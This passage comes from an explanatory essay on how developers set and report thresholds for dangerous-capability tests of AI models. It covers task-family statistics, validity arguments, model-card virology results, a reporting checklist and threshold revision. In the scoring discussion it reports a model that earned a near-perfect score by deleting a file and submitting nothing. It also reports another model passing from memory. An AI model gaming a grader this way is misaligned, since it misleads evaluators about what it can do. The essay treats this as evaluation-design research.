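A model that passes eight tasks is cleared in the first two rows and undecided in the other three. A model that passes 13 is flagged only in the first two rows. Under every assumption in the table, a model that passes five or fewer is cleared and one that passes 17 or more is flagged. If a model passes six, seven or eight, the developer should report that the verdict depends on the assumed correlation.

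If the panel overestimates the borderline model by 0.1 on every task, the model's true average is 0.4. With the points at 7 and 15, the test then clears that model 32% of the time, compared with 13% if the panel is right. If the panel is right, doubling the common shift to 0.2 would raise the rate from 13% to 28%. Checking the panel's predictions against existing models is therefore worth about as much effort as studying the correlation.

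### Two large families, or a count of families

The developer could have saved money by building only two simulated systems with 12 tasks on each, but with the central assumptions and the same two points, the results would have been much worse.

| Design | Effective number | Clears model at 0.7 | Clears model at 0.5 | Flags model at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight families of three | 9.0 | 0.6% | 13.2% | 2.9% |
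| Two families of twelve | 4.6 | 5.3% | 22.8% | 9.7% |

The test now clears a clearly dangerous model about eight times as often, although the number of tasks is the same.

Another option is to count families instead of tasks, so that a model can't collect many passes from one system that happens to suit it. But this loses information, as PLAB's count of stations does. Suppose a model passes a family by passing at least two of its three tasks, and is flagged if it passes at least four of the eight families. Under the central assumption, this rule misses the dangerous model 7.6% of the time and flags the harmless one 19.7% of the time. Counting tasks with a cut of 11 gives almost the same false-alarm rate but misses the dangerous model only 5.2% of the time.

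Counting families makes more sense when their sizes are very unequal, since one large family could otherwise dominate the total. It may also fit the threat better, because an attacker who can choose the target needs a model that is excellent at one kind of attack. Twelve passes spread over eight families may therefore be less worrying than nine passes in three families. But a rule that flags any model with a perfect score in one family would flag the harmless model 54% of the time. With only three tasks per family, a perfect score is too easy to get by luck, so it should lead to more testing on that kind of task rather than to a verdict.

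### Whether the count stands for the danger

These error rates concern a model's success on tasks of this kind, and they would be the same if the tasks had nothing to do with real attacks. Whether success on the tasks reflects an ability to carry out real attacks is a question of what exam researchers call validity. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) introduced a common way to organise the evidence for it.

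Kane starts by writing out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion or a decision, including its assumptions. He calls this the interpretive argument. The validity argument is the case for believing it. The most important evidence concerns the weakest steps in the interpretive argument, and focusing on those steps keeps researchers from collecting whatever evidence is easiest to get. Kane says that a field with good methods but no way to choose between them can make rapid progress without knowing whether it is going in the right direction.

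*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015) lists the four steps that Kane identifies. Applied to the 24 tasks, they are as follows.

| Step | Claim in the example | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A recorded pass means that the model broke in as intended | Logs, and human checks of the checking program |
| Generalisation | The score reflects how the model does on such tasks in general | Plan for choosing the tasks, number of families, repeated runs |
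| Extrapolation | Success on such tasks means success against real companies | Realistic targets, trials with people, known incidents |
| Implications | Restricting flagged models prevents more harm than it causes | Costs of both errors, tests of the safeguards |

The kinds of evidence for the first three steps follow *Validation of educational assessments*, which suggests, for example, selecting and training raters to support scoring and using an authentic setting to support extrapolation.

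Scoring can give a model credit it didn't earn. Gekker and colleagues cite a model that passed a task by writing out a command together with the correct contents of a file it had never opened, evidently from memory. Another system, which had to reproduce a file exactly, got a nearly perfect score after deleting the file and submitting nothing.

The recursion and its tables deal almost entirely with generalisation. Exam research has a similar imbalance. Kane quotes the psychometricians Feldt and Brennan, who explained that work on reliability has rigorous mathematics and needs only the test's own data, while work on validity depends more on subjective judgement. Work on a safety threshold can easily become unbalanced in the same way. For the 24 tasks, the most doubtful step is probably extrapolation, because real networks have defenders and the simulated ones may not. Before adding a ninth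 family, the developer should probably test how far a few programmers can get with the model against a realistic, defended network.

### Two tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview contains both kinds of evidence about one threat, the production of known biological weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two long virology tasks, in which it works alone with software tools. Anthropic considered anything above 0.80 notable.

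In the other test, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric with 18 critical points, where any error would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. A group with only the internet did significantly worse, and ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

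The same model was above the line on one test and well short of it on the other. Clumsy users don't seem to be the reason, because the model averaged 4.0 critical failures in five runs where it wrote the protocol on its own. The difference in scoring probably explains part of the gap. A rubric gives credit for every correct step, whereas a protocol fails if one critical step is wrong. If a plan has 18 independent critical steps and a 0.94 probability of getting each one right, it gets all of them right only about a third of the time.

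The task scores indicate that the model can plan much of the work and that these tasks can no longer rule out the danger. They don't show that anyone could follow the plan to a working virus. The trial is better evidence on that question. In it, 16 hours with the model did not bring a typical biologist close to a working protocol, which is limited reassurance. People with only basic training, the group in the CB-1 definition, would presumably have done no better.

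The trial doesn't rule out that someone could succeed with the model's help. Anthropic's threshold concerns the average participant, but one working protocol might be enough for an attacker. The best of the 12 protocols had two critical failures, but the 95% Wilson interval still allows a true rate of protocols without critical failures of up to 24%. An attacker with a laboratory could also find and correct errors that the participants had no chance to notice. On the other hand, Anthropic points out that even a perfect protocol for this kind of virus is hard to carry out.

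Anthropic applied its CB-1 safeguards anyway. More than a dozen experts had also probed the model, and their median rating was that it saved an expert meaningful time, which met another of the company's criteria for notable capability. Applying the safeguards was reasonable, given the harm that could follow from missing a real danger. The trial did not confirm the danger, but it was too small to outweigh the other two results.

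#### Newer results

The virology scores have since moved back and forth across the line.

| Model | Card | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

A rule based on the first task alone would have flagged Mythos Preview, cleared the more capable Mythos 5 and flagged Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the drop in June to shorter answers, which often left out small steps that the rubric rewards, and doesn't believe the model had lost any relevant ability. In Kane's terms, the fault lies in scoring, and adding tasks with the same rubric wouldn't fix it.

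The protocol trial is not among the tests that Anthropic lists for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, so there is no newer pair of results to compare with April's. The company has put more effort into exercises about novel biology, which bear on CB-2. In June, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams with one, and Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 capability from any single test. Even if the two kinds of team were equally good, teams without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five. Anthropic reports that the specialists did slightly better in the September exercise, but that the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart.

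The November card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, has a contrast like the one in April. Thirteen of 16 participants in one exercise said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants can judge how much time a model saves them, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the result would work, so a threshold shouldn't rest on their impressions alone.

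### What a published threshold should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* offers a checklist for judging whether a developer has explained a test well enough. The checklist, developed in consultation with 23 experts, is for chemical and biological question sets and tasks, but the paper predicts that it will extend easily to cybersecurity. Its six parts cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human baseline, and the interpretation.

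The next table sets the 24-task example against the checklist. The third column gives what the developer would publish.

| Item | On the checklist? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Results that rule the capability in or out | Yes | Clear at 7 or fewer, flag at 15 or more |
| Number of tasks | Yes | 24 |
| How the tasks group together | No | Eight families of three, one checking program |
| Scoring method | Yes | Any success in five attempts |
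| Number of runs and uncertainty | Yes | 120 attempts, with the range of verdicts by assumption |
| Assumed correlation and resulting error rates | No | 0.3 within families, common shift of 0.1, with the table of cuts |
| The panel's estimate for a borderline model | No | 12.0, with the spread between panellists |
| Conditions that would overturn the conclusion, and whether the developer fixed them in advance | Yes | A common shift of 0.2 would make six or seven passes undecided |
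| Rule for revising the threshold | No | New panel estimates and a new calculation |

The checklist covers the score and the test conditions well. Its main gap for a counting rule is that it includes the number of tasks but not how they are grouped. The designs with eight and two families would have the same entry for that item, though one clears a clearly dangerous model eight times as often as the other. The error rates and the panel's estimate also matter, because without them a reader can see where the cut is but not how many dangerous models it lets through.

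The checklist also covers how long the staff had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements over what the results meant. These two items deserve more attention than they usually get, because a reader could use them to judge how seriously the company took the second stage for a model in the undecided zone.

Publishing some details could help attackers or let later models train on the tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publishing that body's statement. In the example, the developer could publish the family sizes and the panel's estimates without describing any task. A good score on the checklist wouldn't mean the threshold was good, because *STREAM (ChemBio)* assesses the reporting and not the quality of the test.

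### Revising the threshold

Suppose the three web-application tasks leak onto the internet, and new models learn the solutions in training. A harmless model that would have passed 0.9 of them on average now passes all three, which adds about two to its score. The leak mostly causes false alarms. The developer would make a more dangerous mistake by then removing the leaked tasks and keeping the old points.

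The leaked family was the easiest, and the panel expected the borderline model to pass 2.25 of its tasks. Without that family, the model's expected score falls from 12.0 to 9.75. If the developer still clears models with seven passes or fewer, the borderline model has about a 28% chance of being cleared, up from 13%. The developer should subtract the panel's estimate for the lost tasks from the rule-out point, which suggests a new point of about five, and then rerun the calculation for the remaining 21 tasks. With a rule-out point of five, the chance of clearing the borderline model falls to about 12%.

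Replacing the family works the same way. If the panel rates the three new tasks at 0.45 each, the expected score is 11.1. With the points still at 7 and 15, the test would clear the borderline model about 19% of the time. Lowering both points by one task restores the original 13%. The new family also needs its own simulated system so that the correlation doesn't rise.

To catch leaks early, the developer can keep a private variant of each task. Gekker and colleagues suggest a demanding standard, that recognising the variant's connection to the original task should be harder than solving the variant. If a model passes the published version and fails the variant, memory is a likely explanation.

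Tasks can also become too easy without leaking. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Changing k can't fix this. The developer has to add harder task families and ask the panel for new estimates.

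Even a small technical change to a test is a reason to rerun older models. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology questions that include images in September, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic didn't consider the differences meaningful, and both models were far above the 0.221 line, but the same change could have altered the verdict on a model near a threshold.

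The developer should publish each revision with the old and new points and the reason for the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets a good precedent with a section on changes to its policy, including the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. The company was less careful with the DNA-screening test. In June, a model reached the higher level of concern if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September it had to do so for all ten, and the card's description of the test doesn't mention the change.
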